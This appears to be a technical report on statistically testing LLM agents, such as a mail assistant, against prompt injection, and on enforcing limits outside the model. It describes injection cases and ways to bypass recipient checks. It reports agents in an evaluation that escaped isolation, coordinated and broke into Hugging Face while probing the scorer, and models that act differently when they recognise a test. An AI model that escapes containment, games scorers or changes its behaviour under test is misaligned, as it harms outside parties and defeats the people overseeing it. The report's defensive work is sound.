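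Some failures leave no trace except text, such as a summary that leads staff to pay a fake supplier. A person who knows the business can judge such text best, but people are slow and disagree. A language-model grader can read thousands of summaries in an hour. However, the attacker has influenced the text it reads, and a summary may contain a sentence written to make the grader pass it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that superficial features of a text can reverse safety graders' verdicts.

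Most test suites need several of these oracles. For the mail assistant, testers can determine from the log whether an invoice was sent out, and they can use a grader to flag suspicious summaries for a person to read.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Suppose the assistant may search the company's documents while it summarises. Nobody has written down which documents it should open for a message about a late delivery, but the tester knows that a line hidden in white text shouldn't affect the choice. She runs the original message 200 times and a copy with the hidden line 200 times. The assistant never opens the payroll folder for the original, but opens it in six runs for the copy. If the line had no effect, all six runs would come from the same version of the message only about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

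Metamorphic testing, one of the techniques that ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 describes for systems without a known answer, checks relations between outputs. For example, an assistant that should refuse a request in English should also refuse it in French, and removing a permission should never lead the assistant to open more documents.

In deterministic software, one pair of runs is enough to show that a relation has been violated. With the mail assistant, the tester has to compare rates and know how much identical runs differ. If the assistant opens different documents in 15% of identical reruns, comparing single pairs produces a false alarm 15% of the time. The method also can't detect an error that affects both sets of runs equally, so an assistant that opens the payroll folder for every message would pass.

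### How grader error distorts low rates

Suppose a grader detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. If it flags 300 of 10,000 runs, or 3%, the true attack success rate is only about 1.1%. About 114 attacks succeeded, and the grader detected about 102 of them. The other 198 or so flags, two thirds of the total, are false.

To get the general formula, let θ be the true failure rate and p the share of runs that the grader flags. Let q₁ be the share of real failures it flags, known as its sensitivity, and q₀ the share of harmless outputs it passes, known as its specificity. Flags come from both groups, so

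p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, this is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or 1.14%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same bias. This grader overstates true rates below one in six and understates those above it, so it makes secure systems look worse than they are and insecure ones look better.

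The tester also has to estimate the grader's two error rates, by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. If she measured the 2% false-flag rate on 200 harmless outputs and the 90% detection rate on 100 real failures, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from 0% to 3.0%. More test runs would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the four false flags among the 200 harmless outputs. With 40 false flags among 2,000, the interval shrinks to between 0.3% and 1.9%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, about ten of each kind, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

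When failures are rare, it often takes less work to have a person check every flag. In the example, that means reading 300 outputs and confirming about 102 as failures. Dividing by 0.9 to account for the failures the grader missed gives 113, or 1.1% again. A series with no flags needs the same adjustment. If the grader misses one failure in ten, 299 runs without a flag support a claim that the failure rate is below 1.1%, and supporting a claim that it is below 1% takes 332 runs.

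The correction still works if the labelled set and the test contain different proportions of failures. But the grader has to make errors at the same rates on both, and it may miss most attacks of a new kind.

### Graders that change their verdicts

Graders are also non-deterministic. Ayyagari ran four graders ten times each on the same pairs of answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a per-item flip rate of 4.9%. Changes were concentrated in close calls. The flip rate was about 40% on items where the verdict changed, which implies that the verdict changed on roughly one item in eight. Across all four graders, the rate ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, to 9.7%. All four ran on one cloud platform, so part of the difference may come from the serving software.

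These graders were choosing the better of two answers, and a security verdict may be more clear-cut. The closest evidence is in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 774 runs where an agent had not finished its assigned review. Claude Opus 4.8 graded whether the agent's report disclosed the gap, omitted it or claimed full coverage. It graded each identical record eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether the agent had made a false claim or only omitted the gap.

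Agreement is lower in other conditions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a grader's agreement with itself was 86% at temperature 1, and agreement between different graders was 76%. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) compared the effect of changing a grader's instructions with that of plain reruns, much as a metamorphic test does. When the grader had to give its verdict without reasoning, and without several other instructions, outcomes changed on 28.2 percentage points more prompts than in plain reruns, but the total score fell by only 4.09 points. Telling the grader to put accuracy first changed outcomes on 6.7 percentage points more prompts than reruns did and hardly moved the total. A stable total is therefore poor evidence for any single verdict, which is what a developer gets when one run is flagged.

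Repeatability also doesn't show that a grader is right. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.979 on the JudgeBench benchmark, where 1 is perfect, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of items. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same reliability, but the swap changed its verdict on 2.0% of items. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small graders with human ratings, and the more consistent one agreed less with the humans.

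Majority votes reduce only random error. If a grader is wrong 5% of the time at random, a majority vote of three is wrong 0.7% of the time. On a close call where the grader is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time. If the error comes from a fixed bias, voting does not correct it. The tester should keep every transcript so that she can grade it again, because the grader may become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one during the study.

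### Reporting a failure that comes and goes

Once the oracle has confirmed a failure, someone else has to be able to reproduce it. Google's 2024 *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* described how difficult this is. In a year, Google had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products through its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Sometimes even a well-written report with a video wasn't enough to reproduce the issue. Closely related models respond differently, and an issue can vanish and return as the model's tuning changes. When an attack failed to reproduce, Google's staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the failure happened only about once in a hundred tries.

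For a one-in-a-hundred failure, ten tries have less than a 10% chance of showing it. A useful report therefore tells the recipient how long to keep trying. It should contain:

- the configuration, as far as the reporter can see it, with the date and time of each run
- the full transcript of a failing run, including every tool call and response, and of a passing run for comparison
- the number of tries, including the unsuccessful ones, and the number of successes
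- whether each try used the same message and started from a fresh session
- the rule that decided what counted as a success
- any conversation or request ID, because outsiders often can't see the model version or the system prompt

If the reporter saw the failure in 3 of 60 tries, the observed rate is 5%, and at that rate a developer needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0% to 13.9%, and at the low end she would need nearly 300 tries. She can't estimate the rate from a video of one failure, because the reporter may have made any number of other tries. Deterministic replay avoids the problem, but few outsiders have access to it.

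### What bug bounties and the CVE system require

Developers' rules on reproducibility differ widely. OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems in March. Jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns. The bounty covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, but only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The mail assistant's original flaw, which appeared in one run in ten, would not qualify, although an attacker with seven tries would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

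The published rule also omits the number of tries needed to establish the 50%. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at least five times in 37% of ten-try tests, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short in 17% of them. The threshold is a defensible way to limit what OpenAI pays for and the time its staff spend on each report, but it would be a bad way to decide what to fix.

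OpenAI's earlier *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) tested reliability differently, by asking for one prompt that would get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat. A prompt that worked on each question 80% of the time, independently, would clear all ten in only 11% of attempts.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version but sets no percentage for how often it must recur. It also asks for the conversation ID, presumably so staff can find their own record of a failure that may not recur. For its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty in early 2026, Microsoft also asked reporters to describe how the system should have behaved, in effect a test oracle.

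However, reliability has affected the size of the payment. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* set the standard until 20 October 2026. It classed a report as low quality if it lacked a reliable proof of concept, which had to "reproduce reliably within a reasonable period of time". In the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, a low-quality report of a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection earned $2,000 instead of $8,000. The main Copilot programme now rates reports as complete or not complete and pays $8,000 or $800 in that category. SecurityWeek reports that in Microsoft's .NET bounty, completeness depends on a fully functional exploit. If the Copilot rating works the same way, an injection that works one time in ten could earn $8,000 or $800, depending on whether it counts as functional.

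Microsoft rates severity mainly by impact, so an injection that steals another user's data without a click is critical. Staff also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit, but the classification has no minimum success rate. This suits intermittent flaws better than a reproducibility threshold does, because it accounts for the rare but damaging thefts that CAISI warned about.

Google's dedicated AI bounty programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* (October 2025).

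The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier. Authorised organisations, often the suppliers themselves, assign the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, tells them to assign one when they have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability and expect it to be public. The criteria don't include a reproduction rate. An organisation may not base its decision only on the type of technology, such as AI, and should assign an identifier if it can't reach a clear decision.

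Under another rule, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique is not normally a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This probably excludes many jailbreaks. A filter's failure to catch 2% of hostile messages, for example, probably would not count as a vulnerability. An assistant that lets a stranger's email trigger an outgoing invoice could qualify, even if this happened in only one run in ten, because it violates a security policy.

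Whether a model itself can have a CVE is contested. NVIDIA, which develops models and so has an interest in the question, argues that susceptibility to adversarial inputs is a statistical property of a model, not a vulnerability in the CVE sense. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record a similar view from its AI working group, which found that most issues arise in applications. Identifiers for applications do exist. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 records under one weakness category. The latest, from November 2026, concerns a chat assistant that reveals its system prompt. Microsoft explicitly does not count such disclosure as a vulnerability.

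### Confirming that a fix worked

Suppose an attack worked in 5% of runs. The developer changes the system prompt and runs the attack 20 more times, and it never works. If the change had no effect, the chance of this result would still be 0.95^20, or about 36%. She would need 59 runs without a successful attack to bring that chance below 5%.

Those 59 runs show only that the rate is now below about 5%. She needs 598 clean runs to show that it has fallen to less than a tenth of the old rate. If the 5% came from 3 successes in 60 tries, the old rate may have been as low as 1%, and at that rate 59 clean runs would occur more than half the time without any fix.

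Retesting only the attacks that succeeded can make an ineffective patch look like an improvement. Suppose a team runs 1,000 injections once each against an assistant that follows every one of them 2% of the time. About 20 succeed, and the team patches the system and reruns those 20. Even if the patch does nothing, 19 or 20 of them will probably fail, because most of the first successes were luck and each attack still has only a 2% chance of working. The team should first rerun the selected attacks on the old version, then compare the new version with that result. Testing both versions in the same period also helps avoid mistaking the effect of a provider's update for that of the patch.

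Replaying the failing run with its original seed adds little evidence about whether the fix worked. A new sentence in the system prompt changes the scores of later tokens, so the same seed may no longer produce the "forward" command even if the command is as likely as before.

The developer should also test wordings of the attack that nobody used while writing the patch, because a fix may block one wording without removing the underlying weakness. Fixes to ordinary software can also be incomplete, and the CVE rules let the assigning organisation treat any remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with its own identifier.

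### Side effects of a patch

A conventional patch changes a few lines of code, and a developer can usually work out which functions use them. A model, however, handles injections with the same parameters it uses for every other task, so retraining it to ignore instructions in emails also shifts token scores in unrelated tasks. The assistant may start ignoring a manager's genuine request to forward a document because it resembles the training examples. Adding a sentence to the system prompt has a similar effect, since the prompt precedes every request. Even a small shift can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, as rounding can.

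Retraining can also bring back an old flaw, as Google saw when issues disappeared and then reappeared. After each patch, a team therefore needs to repeat its tests for earlier attacks and measure how well the assistant still does its normal work. A conventional code filter placed after the model has fewer side effects because it doesn't change the model's output, although it can still block legitimate mail.

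### A release gate that doesn't depend on luck

A release gate is a check that a new version must pass before customers get it. Software teams commonly require every test to pass. With 200 tests that each pass 99% of the time, that rule would block 87% of releases even when nothing had got worse. Teams under pressure respond by rerunning failed tests until they pass, which also lets bad versions through.

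A better gate starts from two failure rates, one that the company is content to release and one that it wants to block. The tester then chooses the number of runs and the number of failures allowed so that both decisions are usually right. Suppose the company accepts 1% and wants to block 5%. The table gives the probability that a version passes three possible gates:

| True failure rate | 20 runs, no failures allowed | 59 runs, no failures allowed | 181 runs, up to 4 failures allowed |
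|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 96% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 96% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 22% | 53% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 5% |

The gate with 20 runs passes bad versions too often, and the one with 59 runs blocks nearly half of the acceptable ones. The gate with 181 runs gives the right result for each kind at least 95% of the time. Versions whose rates fall between the two still pass or fail largely by chance, and narrowing that range takes more runs. A 5% rate is far too high for an assistant that handles invoices, but dividing both rates by ten requires about ten times as many runs.

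Retries weaken this gate, as they do any other test. One complete retry after a failure nearly doubles the chance that a 5% version gets through, from 4.9% to 9.6%. Using several gates together makes it more likely that a good version is blocked. Twenty independent gates that each wrongly block a good version 5% of the time will together block it 64% of the time, so each gate needs a lower error rate and more runs. Any real leak deserves investigation, even when the gate allows four, because its transcript may reveal a weakness that an attacker could exploit every time.

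Grader error can make the gate unreliable. With the grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, a version that never produces a harmful output would still get five or more flags in 181 runs, and so fail the gate, about 30% of the time. A person can remove that error by reading the flagged transcripts before they are counted, and a harmless version would produce only about four.

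## Automated validation at large scale

To claim that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of getting an invoice out of the mail assistant, the tester needs about 5,840 clean runs. If she spends two minutes sending each message and reading the result, that takes nearly five working weeks, and she has to start again whenever someone edits the system prompt. In practice, a program has to send most of the messages and check most of the results.

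### Testing in volume and testing at speed

An AI system's output varies, so a tester needs to run thousands of tests on it. It hardly matters whether they finish in an hour or overnight, although companies that sell automated testing often talk about scale and speed as if they were the same thing.

Fast validation also helps against attackers who use AI, whether or not the defences under test contain any. Picus Security's *AI Everywhere, Defenses Unproven* (2026), a vendor's session on Gartner's events programme, describes attackers who chain vulnerabilities together in seconds while companies assume that their defences hold. Picus proposes software that imitates real attacks, ranks the weaknesses it finds, helps to repair them and retests after every fix. The useful measure is the delay between a change to the defences and the next test. If a company relies on an annual penetration test,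 a firewall rule broken by a change may stay broken until the next one.

Even a fast test needs to be repeated, because the attacking AI's behavior also varies. Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. If a company used an attacker with that success rate to check a useless fix, the fix would pass a single retest 70% of the time. It would take nine retests to bring the chance of the fix passing all of them below 5%. These tests can also be slow, as the long runs on Zero Energy showed.

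Buyers also need a way to judge the AI tester. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Publications* page lists an Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard, released on 4 November 2026, for AI systems that assist or replace human penetration testers.

### From a list of attacks to monitoring

A pipeline for the mail assistant starts with the outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as an invoice going to an outside address or false payment details in a summary. The company can look for others in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common risks from a software security non-profit. In a University of Washington thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar set out to turn that list into repeatable tests because no unified pipeline did so. In the company's pipeline, an attacking model writes messages aimed at each outcome,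 and people add tricks that the model misses.

Another program then combines 20 basic tricks with 10 languages, 10 encodings and 5 places to hide the text. This produces 10,000 messages, but they contain only 20 different ideas.

Each run starts from a fresh copy of the mailbox, the documents and the clock. A fake outgoing mail server records every message without delivering it. When the run ends, the software deletes the copy, so nothing a message leaves in the assistant's memory can influence the next run.

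The pipeline then determines each result from the mail log and a grader's verdict, and it needs a way to correct the grader's mistakes. In August, Palo Alto Networks (2026) added a feature to its red-teaming product for overruling a verdict and recalculating the score. The company acknowledges that a wrong verdict can inflate the risk score or hide a real vulnerability. However, a team under pressure could use this feature to remove inconvenient failures, so an auditor should see the original verdict beside the new one.

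If 400 runs fail, nobody has time to investigate each of them. Software can sort the failures by which tool the assistant called, what it sent and where. Perhaps 380 of the 400 messages contain a forged note from the finance director. The tester removes the note and runs those messages again. If the failures stop, she has found the cause, and the developer has one weakness to repair instead of 380.

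The next version has to go through the same tests. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) describes automated prompt-injection tests that run when developers build a new version. Running the full set after every small edit may be wasteful, so a team could use a short gate, such as the one with 181 runs, for each edit and save the full set for releases. The team should also keep some of the attacks hidden from its developers.

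Validation continues after release through monitoring, but successful attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so most alerts will be false. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 messages a month and ten attacks succeed. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand produces about 109 alerts, nine of them real. At the 2% false-flag rate used earlier, staff would have to read about 2,000 alerts. Each confirmed attack goes back to the start of the pipeline as a new test case. The constant red teaming that Vassilev recommends amounts to repeating this process indefinitely.

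### The cost of one campaign

An agent uses more tokens than its messages contain, because the software usually resends the whole text so far to the model at every step. Suppose the mail assistant takes four steps per message. The first call contains 3,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and mail, and each later call adds 500. In total, the model reads 3,000 + 3,500 + 4,000 + 4,500 = 15,000 tokens and writes perhaps 1,000. A grader then reads the 5,000-token record and writes 100.

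The prices in this table are assumptions, which a tester can replace with her provider's:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $0.40 | $5 |
| Price per million tokens written | $2 | $25 |
| Assistant, one run | $0.008 | $0.10 |
| Grader, one run | $0.0022 | $0.0275 |
| Campaign of 10,000 runs | $102 | $1,275 |
| Two campaigns a week for a year | about $10,600 | about $132,600 |

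An attacking model that reads each record and writes a new 500-token message would add about 30%. If each run takes 20 seconds, the campaign takes 56 hours one run at a time, or 33 minutes with 100 runs in parallel.

Human review soon costs more than running the small model. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, someone has to read about 200 false alarms per campaign. At two minutes each and $60 an hour, the review costs $400, four times the computing bill. A more accurate grader may therefore save more money than a cheaper model.

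Long tasks reverse the balance. At the price of a Zero Energy run, even a 59-run check after each change would cost nearly $10,000.

### Two laboratories that test AI firewalls

An AI firewall sits between an application and its model and inspects what passes in each direction. A company might buy one for its mail assistant instead of writing its own filter. Two private laboratories, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, announced independent tests of such products in the spring of 2026. The labs' descriptions of their methods are their own claims.

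SecureIQLab had presented its thinking the previous autumn in Lisbon, at a conference of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Ellis (2025) argued in *Orchestrating Uncertainty*, presented there, that validation should cover multi-agent systems, including feedback loops between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Ellis asserts in the abstract that most AI vendors lack a deep understanding of such risks, but gives no figures there. Ellis is a vice-president of SecureIQLab and sits on AMTSO's board (AMTSO, 2025).

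SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the test plan that followed in March, has a narrower scope. It excludes standalone firewalls for agents and devotes one scenario to models that take actions they shouldn't. Of its 32 scenarios, eight cover the model's input, 13 cover its output, three cover retrieved documents, and eight cover harmless requests that a firewall might wrongly block. One of these last eight checks whether a product mistakes ordinary invoice numbers for secret credentials, an error that would matter a great deal to the mail assistant's users. The laboratory names 18 products it has considered and tests each with its supplier's recommended default settings.

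In March, NSS Labs (2026) described hundreds of thousands of test executions across seven areas, with the test-equipment company Keysight as lead partner. By late April, NSS Labs had added an eighth area, cross-model integration, and put the number of attack variations in the hundreds of thousands (NSS Labs, 2026). NSS Labs doesn't show suppliers all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to prepare. But it tests each product only on the features the supplier documents, so two products may face different tests.

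| | SecureIQLab | NSS Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 scenarios | Hundreds of thousands of attack variations |
| Repeats of each case | "Multiple iterations", with no number | Not stated in its announcements |
| Uncertainty of scores | No measure in the test plan | Not mentioned in its announcements |
| Planned publication | 20 July 2026 | No date announced |
| Results | Apparently none published | Apparently none published |

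The missing number of repeats matters because of how SecureIQLab scores products. A product gets 100% if it blocks and logs an attack, 75% if it blocks without logging, 25% if it only logs and 0% if it does neither. The scale has no score for a product that blocks the same attack only some of the time. If the laboratory averages the iterations, a product that blocks and logs nine attempts out of ten and misses the tenth gets 90%, while a product that blocks every attempt but logs none gets 75%. An attacker with ten tries would get past the higher-scoring product 65% of the time but would never get past the other.

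If the laboratory instead counts the worst iteration, the score depends on the number of iterations. A product that misses an attack 5% of the time would fail 14% of tests with three iterations and 64% of tests with 20. Either rule could be reasonable, but a buyer can't interpret the score without knowing which rule the laboratory used and how many iterations it ran.

Retests could also favour suppliers, who have two weeks to dispute their results. SecureIQLab repeats a limited number of tests where it confirms a configuration error. Suppliers will mostly look for such errors after bad results, and some of those retests will pass by luck, as some do after a patch that fixes nothing. Also retesting a random sample of the tests that passed the first time would show how much of the improvement comes from the corrected settings.

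SecureIQLab (2026) announced its plan as the first independent methodology for AI security products and says it pays for the tests itself. It may also sell suppliers the right to use their results in marketing, so it can earn money from companies that do well. Ellis signed the plan's statement of compliance with AMTSO's rules, which covers public notice, equal treatment, conflicts of interest and funding but contains no promise about statistics. NSS Labs also has commercial ties. It worked with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and F5 on two papers about evaluating AI security (NSS Labs, 2026), and F5 sells one of the products on SecureIQLab's list. These ties don't show that either laboratory favours anyone, but they are a good reason to want the raw counts.

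NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* reports that the laboratory has begun testing. SecureIQLab aimed to publish before the Black Hat USA security conference in August. The closest thing to a result so far is from a different SecureIQLab programme, which tested 12 cloud firewalls for websites and included some attacks on language models.

In that test, SecureIQLab sent each product 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. On prompt injection, nine of the 12 products scored 100% and the lowest scored 35%. The announcement doesn't give the number of prompt-injection attacks, the number of repeats or any margin of error. If a perfect score came from 20 independent attacks, up to 14% of similar attacks could still get through. The products received only 35 harmless requests meant for language models, so a product that allowed all 35 could still block up to 8%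 of such requests in use. The announcement reports that the average total score rose by 12.3 percentage points in a year, but notes that the two tests covered different groups of suppliers.

### Errors that more runs can't remove

Hundreds of thousands of variations may provide far less information than the same number of independent messages. Suppose a laboratory writes 300,000 messages by varying each of ten techniques 30,000 times, and the correlation within a technique is 0.5. By the formula for repeated prompts, those messages provide only as much information about injections in general as 20 independent ones would. Even if the correlation is 0.1, they are equivalent to only 100 independent messages. The variations are still useful for finding wordings that get past a filter, but they can't show how the filter handles a technique outside those ten.

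Running more tests doesn't correct a biased grader. CLS Security Labs' *NIST AI RMF Use Case Profile* (2026) reports more than 1.5 million attack attempts on over 273 models. With that many independent runs, random error in an overall rate would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. Yet the share of attempts counted as successful ranged from 41.9% to 67.1% depending on which single grader judged them. The document is self-published, so the exact figures deserve caution, but its recommendation to use graders from several suppliers is sensible. Having people label a thousand outputs would do more to show which grader is most accurate than running another million attempts.

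Test conditions can also differ from real use in ways that affect every run alike. Testing the default settings shows what a customer gets on the first day, but an administrator may later relax a rule that blocks too much mail. Artificial documents are safer to use than customers' files, but they are usually tidier. To get a figure for its own assistant, a company has to test its own configuration with documents that resemble its own.

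A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and an automated pipeline contains plenty of clues. The invoices come from companies that don't exist, every account number follows the same pattern, and the mailbox has no history. Such clues can also appear when the attackers are real people. Irarrázaval's assistant wrote in its memory that the volume of attacks suggested a security exercise.

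Suppose the mail assistant leaks an invoice in 5% of attacks that look real and 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%.

Running more of the same tests would only make the tester more certain of the 1.4% rate, while customers face 5%. To check whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, she can send the same attacks in two settings, one obviously artificial and one built from realistic mail, and compare the rates. If the rates differ, the realistic setting is the better guide. If they match, the model may be treating both settings as tests or neither, so she can't rule out the problem.

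### Tests that reach real systems

Testing an assistant with a hostile message can do real damage if the assistant sends actual email in response. The danger is greater when the agent under test is the attacker, as in AISI's cyber exercises, because the tester has asked it to break into systems.

The AISI exercise in which agents acted against real people and organisations is the clearest warning for anyone planning a large campaign. It had 122 runs, which is few for automated testing. Even if only one of them had involved such actions, a campaign of 10,000 runs would have about 82 at that rate.

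The formula for repeated attacks also applies to harm caused by the tests themselves. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of harming someone outside the laboratory, a campaign of 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Testers are unlikely to notice such a rare containment failure in a pilot, but it becomes likely over the number of runs needed for statistical validation.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a much larger cyber evaluation. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded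 that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Security chiefs discussed the attack at Black Hat the following month, as SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) reports.

The shared board also made the evaluation's results invalid as a measurement. Once agents exchange findings, the 1,200 runs are no longer independent, and one agent's discovery can turn hundreds of failures into successes. Isolating runs from one another therefore keeps the statistics valid, in addition to the protection that isolation from the internet gives people outside the test. SecureIQLab plans to separate the suppliers' test environments to try to stop products from learning from one another's tests.

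Detection was slow. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not learn until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

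A safer set-up blocks all outgoing connections except those on a short list. The model often runs on a provider's servers, so one connection has to stay open. The tester can keep the tools on a sealed machine and pass only the model's text in and out through a small program that she controls. She replaces live websites with recorded copies and uses passwords that work only in the test. Each run gets its own machine without shared storage, and the scorer runs on another machine that the agents can't reach.

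Before any agent runs, she should check that the environment is sealed, using a script that tries to reach an outside address by every route she can think of. During the campaign, a blocked connection attempt should stop the run and alert a person, because the next attempt may find a route the script missed. These measures make the environment less realistic and give the model more clues that it is in a test. The trade-off is easy for a mail assistant, since a fake mail server behaves much like a real one. An agent that needs the open web is much harder to test this way, and recorded pages will cover only the browsing paths somebody recorded.

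## Placing security limits outside the model

A sealed test environment prevents harm even when the agent inside it misbehaves. A company can protect its live mail assistant the same way, by letting the model's output vary and enforcing the security property in conventional code, which a developer can test and sometimes prove correct.

### A rule for outgoing mail

Suppose that in 2% of runs, a company's email assistant obeys an injected instruction to forward an invoice to a stranger. The company sets its mail server to deliver the assistant's messages only if every recipient is on a list of approved addresses. If 10,000 hostile messages arrive in a year, the assistant still tries to send about 200 invoices to strangers, but the server delivers none of them. An attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of making the assistant obey at least once, but the server still blocks any invoice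 it tries to send him.

A server that checks email recipients against an approved list can reduce invoice leaks to zero only if the check is correct and the assistant can't bypass it. The check must compare complete addresses instead of display names and cover blind copies. The assistant could bypass it by sending a calendar invitation or loading an image from a web address that contains the invoice number. If the server uses the contact list as its approved list and the assistant has a tool for adding contacts, an injection can make the assistant add the attacker's address and then send the invoice there.

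These conditions are much easier to test than the model is. In 5,000 runs, the assistant would produce only about 100 forbidden messages for the server to block, but a script that bypasses the model can submit 5,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests an enforcement layer this way, inserting the attacker's tool calls directly into the agent's run as though the model had already obeyed. If the check lets a message through, it will let the same message through every time, so a developer can find the faulty line, fix it and confirm the fix with one rerun.

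The rule does not prevent harm through permitted recipients. An injection can still send one customer's invoice to another customer on the list, or send false payment details to the whole staff. A criminal who controls an approved supplier's mailbox receives whatever the assistant sends there. The rule also does not stop the assistant from writing a misleading summary, because that involves sending nothing. The 2% matters in all these cases, so the company still has to measure it.

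### Five kinds of limit

An address list is one of several limits that a company can enforce outside the model:

| Limit | Example for the mail assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Its account can read one mailbox but not the payroll folder | Misuse of that mailbox |
| Restricted tools | It can save a draft but not send one | A person sends a harmful draft |
| Isolation | It opens attachments on a machine with no network connection | Harmful content in the results that leave the machine |
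| Approval of named actions | A person confirms each payment after seeing the amount and recipient | The person approves a bad payment |
| Origin tracking | An address found in incoming mail can't become a recipient | Harm through values from trusted sources |

Permissions are often broader than the task requires. An attendee's notes on a security conference, *bsides las vegas 2026* (2026), record one speaker's argument that prompt injection is really an authorisation failure, because the agent has the user's full access instead of permission for one task. For example, an assistant asked to summarise today's mail does not need permission to send any.

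Requiring human approval makes security depend on an unreliable component again, because people who see many requests stop reading them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest saving the strictest approvals for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the company. Frequent requests also make an agent less useful, which a count of completed tasks doesn't show. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore argues that autonomy is a better measure of what such defences achieve.

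### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines restricted tools with origin tracking. The developer Simon Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it repairs his earlier design, which used two language models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An attacker who controls an email can't add steps to the plan but can still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, and the plan then sends a document there.

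Suppose a user tells the mail assistant, "Send the March invoice to the customer who asked for it today." CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads today's mail, has the quarantined model find the customer's address, fetches the invoice and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program. It stores the mail in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
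3. The quarantined model reads the mail and returns a value, which has to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. These labels are called capabilities. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels, so the address counts as untrusted because the mail does.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the labels. The policy for sending mail can refuse an untrusted recipient or ask the user to confirm it.

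A hidden instruction in an email to forward a second invoice has no effect, because the program was complete before the assistant opened any mail. If the instruction changes the customer's address instead, the policy blocks the message or shows the address to the user.

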